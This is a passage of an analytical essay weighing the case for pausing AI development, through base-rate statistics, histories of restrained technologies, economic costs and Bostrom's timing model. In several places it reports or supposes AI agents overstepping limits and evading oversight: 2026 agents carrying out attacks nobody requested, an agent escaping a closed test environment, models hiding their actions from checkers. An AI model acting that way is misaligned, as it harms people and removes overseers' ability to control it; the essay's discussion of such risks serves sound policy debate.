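Even a correct average would not settle the dispute, since supporters of a pause worry mainly about tail risk. Surgeons face a similar difficulty when they have performed a new operation many times without a death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the rule of three: if something has not happened in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its chance per case is about 3/n.

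If each of n independent cases has a chance p of catastrophe, the chance that none occurs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule's upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. For 30 cases, the limit is 10% (9.5% exactly). So even if 30 major technologies had arrived without a catastrophe, the record would still be compatible with a chance of nearly 1 in 10 for each new one. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 technologies without a catastrophe.

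Even a 1% chance of harm can be too high if the harm would be about a hundred times the benefit, and the average of past results can then be badly misleading. Suppose each new technology has a 98% chance of doing one unit of good and a 2% chance of doing 100 units of harm. On average, each does about one unit of net harm (0.98 − 2 = −1.02). Yet after 30 such technologies, a society would have a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of having seen only good results.

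A supporter of a pause who uses the 10% as the probability of an AI catastrophe is making a mistake, because it is only an upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new dye for X-ray images. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new dye has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old rate, though there is no reason to think the new dye is that bad. Starting from what doctors know about the old dye, Winkler and colleagues estimate the next patient's chance of a reaction at 0.022%.

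The same method shows how much 30 cases without a catastrophe should change someone's estimate for the thirty-first. If their starting belief carries as much weight as having seen one catastrophe in 10 cases, their estimate should fall from 10% to 2.5% (1 in 40). If it carries as much weight as having seen one in 1,000, their estimate should barely change, from 0.1% to 0.097% (1 in 1,030). Hanson's record is therefore an argument against high estimates of the danger, as long as AI is another case of the same kind.

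Winkler and colleagues also warn that cautious figures can backfire. A screening test for a rare disorder had given about 13,000 correct negative results when one newborn, the daughter of one of the three authors, tested positive. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three limit for the test's false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using a best estimate of that rate. The cautious figure therefore understated the danger to the child. Similarly, an exaggerated figure for AI risk can lead governments to delay treatments that would have saved lives, even though it looks prudent.

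The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and carry the same chance of catastrophe. Computers, the internet and smartphones are closely related, so counting them as three cases overstates the evidence. A more serious problem is that most past technologies could not have caused a global catastrophe. Nobody has described a plausible way for insect-resistant cotton, for example, to kill most of humanity. The safe record of such technologies is therefore weak evidence about the risk from frontier AI.

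### A record that only survivors can keep

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate how often extinction-level catastrophes occur, because no historical record can include the extinction of the people who keep it. If this is right, the absence of a human extinction so far is not reassuring, because anyone alive to check would find that none had happened.

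Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagining a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance and seen life survive for a very long time. The Martian could reasonably conclude that deadly eruptions are rare on Earth. People on Earth have the same facts about eruptions, so they should conclude the same, even though they could not have lived to observe anything else. This seems right, and it means survival does count as evidence.

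The strength of that evidence depends on how long the danger has existed. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from humans' existence for at least 200,000 years that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They tested whether observer selection could undermine this result and found a severe effect only if becoming capable of science takes a nearly fixed length of time, which they consider implausible.

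They add that no similar guarantee exists for dangers our ancestors did not face. By the rule of three, 200,000 years of survival imply that the natural risk is at most 0.0015% a year, but the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons imply only that the risk from nuclear war is at most 3.7% a year. There is hardly any record for AI that can outperform its makers. The shortness of the record is a much bigger problem for Hanson's argument than survivorship bias.

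Opponents of a pause can reply that this reasoning would justify fearing any new technology. No past record can rule out a 1% chance of catastrophe from the next crop or the next telephone either, and a Philippine court stopped Golden Rice over a lack of "full scientific certainty". Hanson argued similarly in 2023, in the comments on the essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that a disaster is hard to take seriously if it requires several unlikely assumptions and its only support is that it is logically possible.

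That reply succeeds against anyone who argues only from the gaps in the record, so supporters of a pause need a reason that applies to AI but not to telephones.

Existing estimates do not establish a reliable probability of existential catastrophe from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that estimates from experts in the field and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, differ about tenfold. Kauk also asked 241 language models, but they were trained on human writing, so their answers are not independent evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for setting limits or comparing policies.

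The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that AI risk has no useful reference class and no precise model, so any probability is a personal judgement (quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*). They direct this objection at people who warn of extinction, but it applies equally to Hanson's argument, because without a reference class the record of other technologies cannot show that AI is probably fine.

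### Hanson's list of differences

Hanson reviews the claimed differences between AI and earlier changes, rejects some, and considers the rest too ordinary to matter.

| Claimed difference | Hanson's answer | Objection to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIs will be smarter and more powerful | Earlier changes were unprecedented too | No earlier technology could outplan the people controlling it |
| AIs will merge into a single agent | Disagrees | Many separate AIs could also do great harm |
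| AIs might lie | Earlier changes were unprecedented too | Testing a reactor or a drug does not depend on its honesty |
| The change will be faster | Earlier changes were unprecedented too | People would have less time to correct mistakes |
| The effects are beyond forecasting | Disagrees | Skilled forecasters differ about tenfold on the worst outcome |
| AI affects more of society | Earlier changes were unprecedented too | Weak, since electricity also affected nearly everything |
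| People will lose jobs | Set up insurance | A reader asked who could afford to pay out |
| AI is a new alien species | AIs are our descendants | Learning from human writing may not produce human aims |
| AI involves new brain designs and no DNA | Earlier changes were unprecedented too | Weak, since neither is dangerous in itself |

Hanson would also use legal liability to modestly deter the worst scenarios. Liability could deter accidents whose damages a company can pay for, but a company that risks causing extinction has no reason to fear a lawsuit afterwards.

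Most of these differences have precedents individually, but they are more worrying in combination. Societies made earlier technologies safer largely by noticing the first injuries and changing the product or the rules, as with thalidomide. This method could fail for a system that is more capable than its overseers, can hide what it is doing and improves within months. Hanson's answers do not address that combination.

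The argument depends heavily on the claim that AIs are our descendants. Hanson thinks AIs inherit human values, including some respect for their ancestors, because developers train them on human writing. He says it is "hardly something to expect" that they will kill us. When a reader of Overcoming Bias answered that evolution is full of such cases, the reply was that to expect an event is to think it more likely than not. But that standard is far too high for deciding whether to take precautions, since people buy smoke alarms without thinking a house fire is more likely than not. Another reader accepted that AIs are descendants but pointed out that parents do not let children drive until they are mature enough, which is an argument for delay.

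### Trends or mechanisms

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to predicting from past trends, because knowing which trend applies already requires some understanding of how the thing being predicted works. It gives the example of a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. To find out whether the bomb would wipe out humanity, a sensible person would work out the effects of the blast, not consult the history of economic growth and object that past upheavals took decades.

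Hanson had extrapolated from earlier economic transitions that the shift to an AI economy would take about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal AIs with the wrong aims. He replied to the essay that its argument offered only uncertainty and no other way to estimate rates. He also objected that critics cannot use an AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners failed to notice it growing, because it is not yet superintelligent during that early growth.

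Reasoning from mechanisms is the only way to learn about a danger that has never occurred, but it has a poor record when nobody checks it. In 1974, for example, biologists had a plausible fear that gene-spliced bacteria could spread cancer, but later tests on mice found very little danger.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows the opposite mistake. AI Futures Project recalls that in March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" saw how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought very bad outcomes unlikely because most of the world does not change quickly. The growthers were right. This is one example chosen with hindsight, and AI Futures Project also mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. But the growthers had evidence for their fear, because they could measure the spread of the virus.

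*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes tests for deciding whether AI continues the pattern of steam and electricity or breaks it. Under one test, AI counts as bounded if computing power, energy and data still limit it. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, so these limits are less reassuring than they seem. Abrupt failures across many fields at once would be another sign of a break, but a warning at that point might be too late to be useful.

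### Whether earlier technologies also ended the world

Matthew Barnett, whose essay on indefinite pauses also opposed a long halt, denies that AI's risks are special. In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, he accepts that human extinction would be new, but argues that major technologies have always destroyed what some people thought of as the world. Farming brought war, slavery and the replacement of whole populations, and it wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures, ending everything that mattered to them. Humanity continued, and Barnett is glad that it took up farming.

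Barnett argues that the world is larger than the human species, just as it was larger than one tribe, and that AIs will be new beings whose lives also matter. Barnett predicts that people and AIs will live together peacefully. In Barnett's view, a violent outcome would be a terrible tragedy, but it would not end the world.

Hanson's historical argument depends on big changes having mostly gone well for the societies that allowed them. It is weaker if farming was a catastrophe for the hunter-gatherers it displaced, because they were in the position that humans might occupy with respect to AI. Most hunter-gatherers never chose farming; farmers outnumbered them and took their land. The early farmers who did choose it expected their own children to benefit.

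The comparison also depends on what AIs are like. The people who replaced hunter-gatherers had lives worth caring about, but nobody knows whether AIs have experiences, or whether a system that had killed everyone would do anything of value. Even if it did, people alive today could reasonably ask their governments not to risk their lives for the sake of AI successors. Barnett's argument is mainly about what to value, so someone who accepts every historical claim in it can still favour a pause.

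Barnett also compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, because AI may soon drive most economic growth. That prospect raises the economic cost of a pause, but it doesn't make the danger from AI any smaller or more ordinary.

### Evidence that would set AI apart

Hanson's demand for concrete reasons is fair, and supporters of a pause can try to meet it. They would need evidence that people could not equally have produced about railways or vaccines, and it would have to come from tests whose results could either support or undermine the case for a pause.

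Researchers can test whether models hide what they are doing from the people checking them, whether more capable models do it more often, and whether training removes the behaviour or only makes it harder to find. If deception became rarer as models improved, and outside researchers tried hard to provoke it and failed, AI would look more like an ordinary technology. Researchers can also measure the share of AI research that AI systems do, and whether progress speeds up as that share grows. A steady pace would support Hanson's view that there will be time to correct mistakes.

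This evidence does not have to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, because even a chance of a few per cent could justify a pause if the loss were large enough and the pause would reduce the risk substantially. A pause that left the danger unchanged would have only drawbacks, however great the danger.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out attacks that no one had requested, and that September another agent escaped from a closed test environment. No reactor or modified crop has done anything comparable, so these incidents are concrete reasons of the sort Hanson asks for. They fall far short of extinction, however, and OpenAI's monitoring quickly detected the September escape. The case for treating AI separately would be much stronger if later models did such things more often and monitors caught them less often.

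## The argument that a pause is possible and affordable

Supporters of a pause cite many of the same cases as Hanson, but they need to show only that slowdowns can last and that societies can afford them, not that the past ones were wise.

### Muddling along

Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, uses US nuclear power to argue that a pause is possible and affordable. No American reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023, because an ordinary regulator kept tightening its rules until new reactors were unprofitable. Nuclear power stayed at about 20% of US electricity, though the government had projected in 1973 that it would supply more than half by 2000. Someone who learned in 1978 that this halt was coming might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state, but other industries kept innovating and growing.

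Heninger is responding to people who think a long halt to AI would end badly. The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of death or severe decline within a century at more than 50% if nobody builds advanced AI, compared with about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. Heninger thinks 50% is far too high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts this century's existential risk at about 1 in 30 from biological threats and 1 in a million from asteroids. But Ord's estimates leave out most of the economic and political decline that Alexander also had in mind, so they only partly support Heninger's objection.

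Other critics, including Matthew Barnett, fear that only a global police state could enforce a long ban. They argue that researchers would move to countries with looser rules, and that better algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous AI on a home computer. Heninger replies that innovation depends on a few places with skilled people, money and stable laws, and rarely moves elsewhere when one of those places regulates it. This is less reassuring for AI than for most technologies, because some Chinese companies are already only months behind the American leaders.

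Heninger also argues that it is easier to stop people from inventing a technology than to stop them from copying it. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, but by Heninger's count only the United States and France developed them independently. A finished AI model is even easier to copy than a bomb, because it is a computer file. Governments would therefore find it easier to prevent the next model than to recall one that anyone can download.

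Most of this evidence concerns halts of about 50 years. Heninger thinks it is useful for judging a pause of 100 years but not one of 1,000. An institution lasts that long only if each generation persuades the next to keep it, and Heninger doubts that a police state would be better at persuading them than ordinary regulators.

### Why people passed up valuable technologies

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from three of Heninger's case studies: nuclear power, human challenge trials and geoengineering. Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, yet climate scientists and activists have prevented almost all experiments.

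Restraint was strongest where social norms supported enforceable rules. Korzekwa thinks that if Pfizer had defied regulators and infected volunteers with COVID-19, it would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps gone out of business. Scientists were especially influential while a technology was new. In 2006, the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke a taboo by publishing a paper on geoengineering, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Opponents of a technology also cited memorable disasters and scandals for decades. Limits on using a technology slowed its development too. For example, companies that built few nuclear reactors did not learn to build them cheaply.

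Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted. Nuclear power would have made the air cleaner for everybody, but a power company can't charge people for clean air. Vaccine makers would have gained little extra revenue by selling two months earlier. Any one company may have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than the $1 trillion that society stood to gain. AI companies can charge for much of what their models do, so they have more reason to resist a pause. Geoengineering is also weak evidence, because its largest benefits would come around the middle of the century and nobody has yet had to turn them down.

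AI Impacts also looked for cases of restraint, so its collection shows that restraint is possible but not how often it works. A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* listed some failures, including bans on alcohol and drugs, the fight against online piracy, and China's attempt to keep silk production to itself. People can do all of the activities these efforts targeted cheaply and in secret. Even Heninger's list includes biological weapons, which the Soviet Union kept developing after it signed a treaty against them.

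### What protesters achieved

Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, surveyed six kinds of technology to see how much public pressure had contributed to restraint. Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest added to the chance of each outcome:

- 30–60 points for the cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment in Sweden, which Swedish environmental groups and the Indigenous Saami Council opposed
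- 30–50 points for Europe's halt to new approvals of modified crops
- 10–30 points for Germany's nuclear phase-out
- 5–25 points for the first national bans on CFCs

Harrison originally estimated the effect of protest by subtracting the chance of restraint without protest from 100%. A reader pointed out that this treats restraint as certain once people had protested. If protest raised the chance from 40% to 60%, it added 20 points, but the original method would have credited it with 60. Harrison corrected the definition, but the ranges are still personal judgements made after only a few hours on each case.

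Another reader objected that none of these movements had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison replied that companies do not necessarily spend what they could. US biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, which Harrison thought was probably more than AI companies were spending. The reader answered that US technology companies had spent $957 million in 2023 alone. That is roughly 40 times the biotechnology companies' yearly average, so Harrison's comparison holds only if no more than about 3% of the technology companies' spending concerned AI. The biotechnology companies also spent their money in the United States, where farmers adopted modified crops quickly, so the case is poor evidence that protesters can defeat a well-funded lobby.

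The same two people disagreed about whether Europe's limits on modified crops amount to a moratorium. The reader noted that the EU imports many modified crops and that European farmers still grow one. Harrison meant the halt in new approvals, and pointed out that Europe plants about 0.1 million hectares of modified crops, while the United States plants more than 70 million.

Their disagreement matters for AI because a country could similarly ban companies from training frontier models while letting people use foreign ones. That might satisfy voters who dislike the AI industry, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model trained abroad.

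### Whether governments could hold back AI

| | Nuclear power | Modified crops | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of payoff | 6–8 years to build a reactor, longer to recover the cost | One season after approval | Less than a year to train and sell a model |
| Money at stake | €73 billion in profits for German owners from running reactors longer | $69 billion a year in harvests lost to bans | $720–740 billion in capital spending by four companies in 2026 |
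| Who must comply | Electricity companies | Seed companies and millions of farmers | A few developers and chip makers |
| Scarce inputs | Reactor fuel and large, visible sites | None, once farmers have seed | Advanced chips for training |
| Rivalry between states | Weak for electricity, strong for weapons | Mostly over trade | Strong, especially between the United States and China |
| Visible accident | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | None, though mad cow disease made Europeans distrust food regulators | Unrequested attacks by AI agents in 2026 |

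Companies clearly have far more invested in AI than they did when supporters first drew these lessons, though the available figures are not directly comparable. Korzekwa put yearly funding for AI at about $100 billion in 2023. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect more than seven times that in capital spending this year, but some of it is not for AI.

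AI investments also pay off sooner than investments in nuclear reactors, and an AI company can finish a model before a legislature finishes debating it. Another reader of Heninger's essay observed that a reactor's long construction makes it hard to keep political support for the investment. The long construction also gives opponents years to sue, protest or change the rules, and every delay adds interest to the builder's debt.

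The small number of companies makes a pause easier. Heninger points out that at several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work. Governments can also make a single developer comply faster than they could make millions of farmers dig up a crop. Anthropic disabled its two most capable models within hours of the US government's June 2026 order, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

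Stopping the training of a new model is harder because it happens out of public view. Anyone can see a reactor under construction, but Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would need access to the computers. As algorithms improve, they would also have to monitor smaller and smaller facilities, so enforcement would become less like regulating nuclear power and more like policing online piracy.

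Heninger also thought that politicians would treat forecasts of enormous gains from AI as ordinary hype. That was reasonable in 2023. According to a reply under the essay, Britain's main strategy document at the time mentioned AI 15 times and nuclear matters 43 times. Heninger's view is less convincing now that the US government has an executive order on "super intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the order made the Census Bureau replace the words "artificial intelligence" in its business survey.

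Rivalry between the United States and China is the biggest obstacle to a worldwide pause, but the two governments have at least begun to talk. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' September meeting. The leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called the planned talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

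In November the two presidents agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time. Neither agreement slows AI development, but they make a later agreement on its pace somewhat easier to imagine, because officials from both countries now have a place to discuss it.

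A serious accident could change what voters and governments will accept, as Fukushima did in Germany. The attacks by OpenAI's agents led the company to pause some of its work, but they were much less visible to the public than a reactor meltdown. Supporters of a pause can't safely wait for a larger accident, because the first one that everybody notices might be the disaster they fear.

Past restraint was often partial, which was enough for most technologies because limiting their use also limited the danger. Two nuclear plants, for example, are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so building fewer reduces the risk. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, an AI pause only as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would fail, because it would not stop every such system from being built.

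Based on this record, the US government could probably make a few American companies pause if it wanted to, and it would not need a police state to do so. But a pause that covered every country would need far more cooperation than the slowdowns of nuclear power or genetically modified crops did.

### Whether other industries could make up the loss

Heninger's nuclear case study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), helps explain why the American economy kept growing despite strict rules on nuclear power. If looser rules had let nuclear power replace coal for another 20% of US electricity (about 800 million megawatt-hours a year), and each megawatt-hour had cost $20 less, Americans would have saved $16 billion a year. That is 4% of the roughly $400 billion they spent on electricity and less than 0.1% of the US economy. Coal and gas plants could supply the same electricity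 at a slightly higher price, so factories and offices carried on much as before.

Matthew Barnett's comparison with pausing electricity in 1880 suggests that AI would be harder to do without. Electricity was a general-purpose technology, one that people use throughout the economy and that leads to many other inventions. In simple economic models, AI that can do people's work raises the growth rate tenfold or more. Such AI would do much of the research and production in other industries, so those industries could not make up for its absence.

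If Barnett is right about growth, the economic record of past slowdowns provides little evidence about the cost of a long AI pause. A pause would also cost more the longer governments wait to start it, because AI would account for more of the economy.

But hardly anyone had electric power in 1880, whereas many businesses already use AI. A pause on training new models would be more like freezing electrical technology in the 1920s, when many factories and homes still had no electricity and electricians could have gone on wiring them for years.

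Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also regard AI as a transformative general-purpose technology, but they expect the pace of change in society to depend more on people and organisations than on better models. A year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet to argue against treating it as a separate, superintelligent species.

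Surveys of businesses support the view that AI is spreading gradually. The US Census Bureau asks companies whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, the share would not reach 80% until about 2033. About 41% of companies with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21–24% of those with fewer than 50.

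AI has also changed little so far at most companies. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 95.7% of American businesses in the Census survey saw no effect on their number of employees over six months. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. That is far more than in the Census survey, which samples different firms and asks only about the past two weeks. But nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year.

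These figures make a short pause look affordable. Businesses could spend it learning to use the models they already have, and much of the expected gain would still arrive. But some businesses may be waiting for more reliable models, and a pause would stall their adoption. Surveys of ordinary businesses are also weak evidence about scientific research, where a few people with a better model might make a discovery that benefits everyone.

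In medicine, slow adoption does not make every delay harmless. Kapoor and colleagues describe the view that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, limit how quickly AI can improve treatment. Discovering another drug a year later may do no harm if promising drugs are already waiting for trials, but if there is no queue, the drug reaches patients a year later, however long its trial takes.

A pause's effect on economic growth also depends on what it restricts. One of Barnett's readers predicted that even if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, growth would accelerate to more than 5% a year as companies adapted existing models to robots and other uses. Barnett doubted this and pointed out that many proposals would limit the supply of chips, which developers also need to train robots. A limit on training frontier models would leave more room for existing AI to spread than a limit on all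 advanced chips.

Kapoor and colleagues think slowing change can buy valuable time, but they do not offer their argument as support for a pause. They criticise people who rely on slowing change as the main way to keep society safe, and want more effort to go into making society resilient. If AI affects the world only as fast as organisations adopt it, there may be time to respond to many of its harms without a pause. But supporters of a pause worry most about a model escaping human control inside the company that built it. Slow adoption would give less protection against this danger, because such a model could do great harm before any other business had adopted it.

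### Large losses in a growing economy

Supporters who call past slowdowns cheap must also account for the deaths. AI Impacts calculates that replacing coal with nuclear power for 20% of US electricity would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, that is worth $200 billion, more than twelve times the $16 billion saved on electricity. If the reactors replaced gas instead, they would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year and save little on electricity. Either way, most of the loss is in health, and it barely shows up in gross domestic product because most people who die from air pollution are old and no longer working.

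Growth continued through these slowdowns, and opponents who call them ruinous have to explain why. *The axis of US decline*, an essay that links opposition to AI with opposition to nuclear power, considers a scenario in which the United States carried out a 1960s plan for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000. Opponents can reasonably say that growth would have been faster with those plants, and Heninger agrees that regulation probably slowed it. But a saving of $16 billion a year is too small to have changed the country's path much. The loss would be much larger if cheap electricity had created new industries, but nobody has measured that.

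National averages also don't show who is harmed most. The restrictions on modified crops hurt Sub-Saharan Africa most, and a long AI pause would affect people differently by age as well as by country. One reader of Heninger's essay objected that most of the people they loved would die of old age within 50 or 60 years, so a halt that long could seem to the reader almost as bad as a catastrophe, even if the economy grew throughout.

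## What delaying AI would cost, and what waiting could gain

The largest benefit expected from AI is an end to most deaths from disease and old age. No earlier technology offered anything comparable, so past slowdowns cannot show how much harm losing it would do. A few researchers have estimated that harm directly. Their conclusions about how long to wait before launching superintelligence range from no time at all to millions of years, mainly because they disagree about whose lives to count.

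### A 97% risk of extinction

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation faces a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. Everyone alive today is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest will die within decades.

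The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, medicine would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07%, which implies an average of roughly 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everybody immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

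(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is so high because it is based on a lifespan of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would be 33%. The threshold would also be lower if few people got the treatment, and one reader of the paper suggested that only billionaires might. If 1% of people lived for 1,400 years and the rest for 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the threshold about 25%.

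Bostrom replied to critics that the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation also leaves out the option that supporters of a pause want, which is to launch later, when the risk is lower.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of extinction at launch falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. Meanwhile people keep dying. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

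P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or 0.07%.
- r is the speed of safety progress, as a continuous rate. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105.

The formula comes from comparing what people gain and lose by waiting a little longer. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would remove 2 percentage points of risk. But each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying that year and therefore missing an 80% chance of a very long life, a loss of 2 points. The gain and loss are almost equal, so the best wait is only eight months.

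The table gives the best waiting times in this model for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
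| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The table corrects the paper's figure of 14.3 years to 31. A reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If research hardly reduces the risk, people die during the wait for almost no gain in safety. If research reduces the risk very quickly, a wait of a year or two is enough. The longest waits make sense between these extremes, when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

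Some of these results change easily when the assumptions change. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. Discounting future years at 3% changes that to a 29-year wait. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching now is best again.

The best time to launch also depends on age. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the same formula gives an ideal wait of about four months for someone who expects to live another ten years, and almost 13 years for someone who expects another 60. Bostrom argues that policies which give extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have the least time to wait.

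### What a one-year pause would have to achieve

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion now alive. Suppose a successful superintelligence would have saved all of them and given them the same very long lives as everyone else. A one-year pause would then cost existing people 0.76% of what they stand to gain, while extinction would cost them all of it. The pause breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.24%. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because the people who die during the pause would have lived only if the launch had succeeded.)

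A one-year delay would break even if it removed about a thirteenth of a 10% risk, which seems possible, or three quarters of a 1% risk, which seems unlikely. A shorter delay would not have to reduce the risk as much. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day waiting period delayed superintelligence by 126 days. On the same assumptions, 21 million lives would be lost during that delay, and it would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.26 percentage points.

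The break-even point also falls if AI would save fewer people. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6.2 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Counting every death equally, the pause would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.076 percentage points. An AI this limited would probably not let people live for centuries either. If each person saved gained ten years, while the average person lost 40 years in an extinction, the break-even point would be about 0.019 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. An opponent of a pause who thinks AI will be an ordinary technology therefore cannot also use the figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which assumes that AI would prevent every death.

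Bostrom's timing model makes a short wait look more than three times as deadly as it would be. It gives everybody a 2.5% chance of dying each year because that matches an average of 40 remaining years. But the true figure is 0.76%, since most people will die in old age rather than next year. With 0.76% in the formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The real answer is a little shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but still far longer than eight months.

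### People who do not exist yet

All of these figures count only people now alive. In 2003 Bostrom also counted future generations, and concluded that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanently ruined future) by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If humanity survives, its descendants could settle other star systems and live there for billions of years. Raising the chance of that future by one percentage point is worth 1% of its length, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years.

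On that view, a one-year pause needs to reduce the risk of extinction by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point to break even, and a pause that slightly raised the risk would be a terrible mistake. The losses from delay therefore hardly matter, and the dispute is about whether a pause would make extinction more or less likely.

The two papers are consistent. The 2003 paper already noted that anyone who cares mainly about people now alive has a reason to hurry, because those people must live long enough to benefit. The 10-million-year figure also depends on giving the very distant future almost full weight. At a discount rate of only 0.1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of a life today.

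Most people's views probably lie between these extremes, and even a little concern for future generations makes a large difference. A reader of Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the wait would grow from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

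Oliver Habryka objected in the same discussion that the paper is a poor guide for policy because it ignores future people. By the same reasoning, he argued, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of living forever. Bostrom answered that the paper examines one moral view, which might be part of a more plausible one, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka accepted that governments care less about future people, but said that this is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

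Habryka is right about that, and the 10% test shows how much it matters. Bostrom is also right that the interests of people now alive deserve a separate calculation. Many of them are old or ill and would lose their only chance of a much longer life if there were a long pause.

### What people want, and who decides

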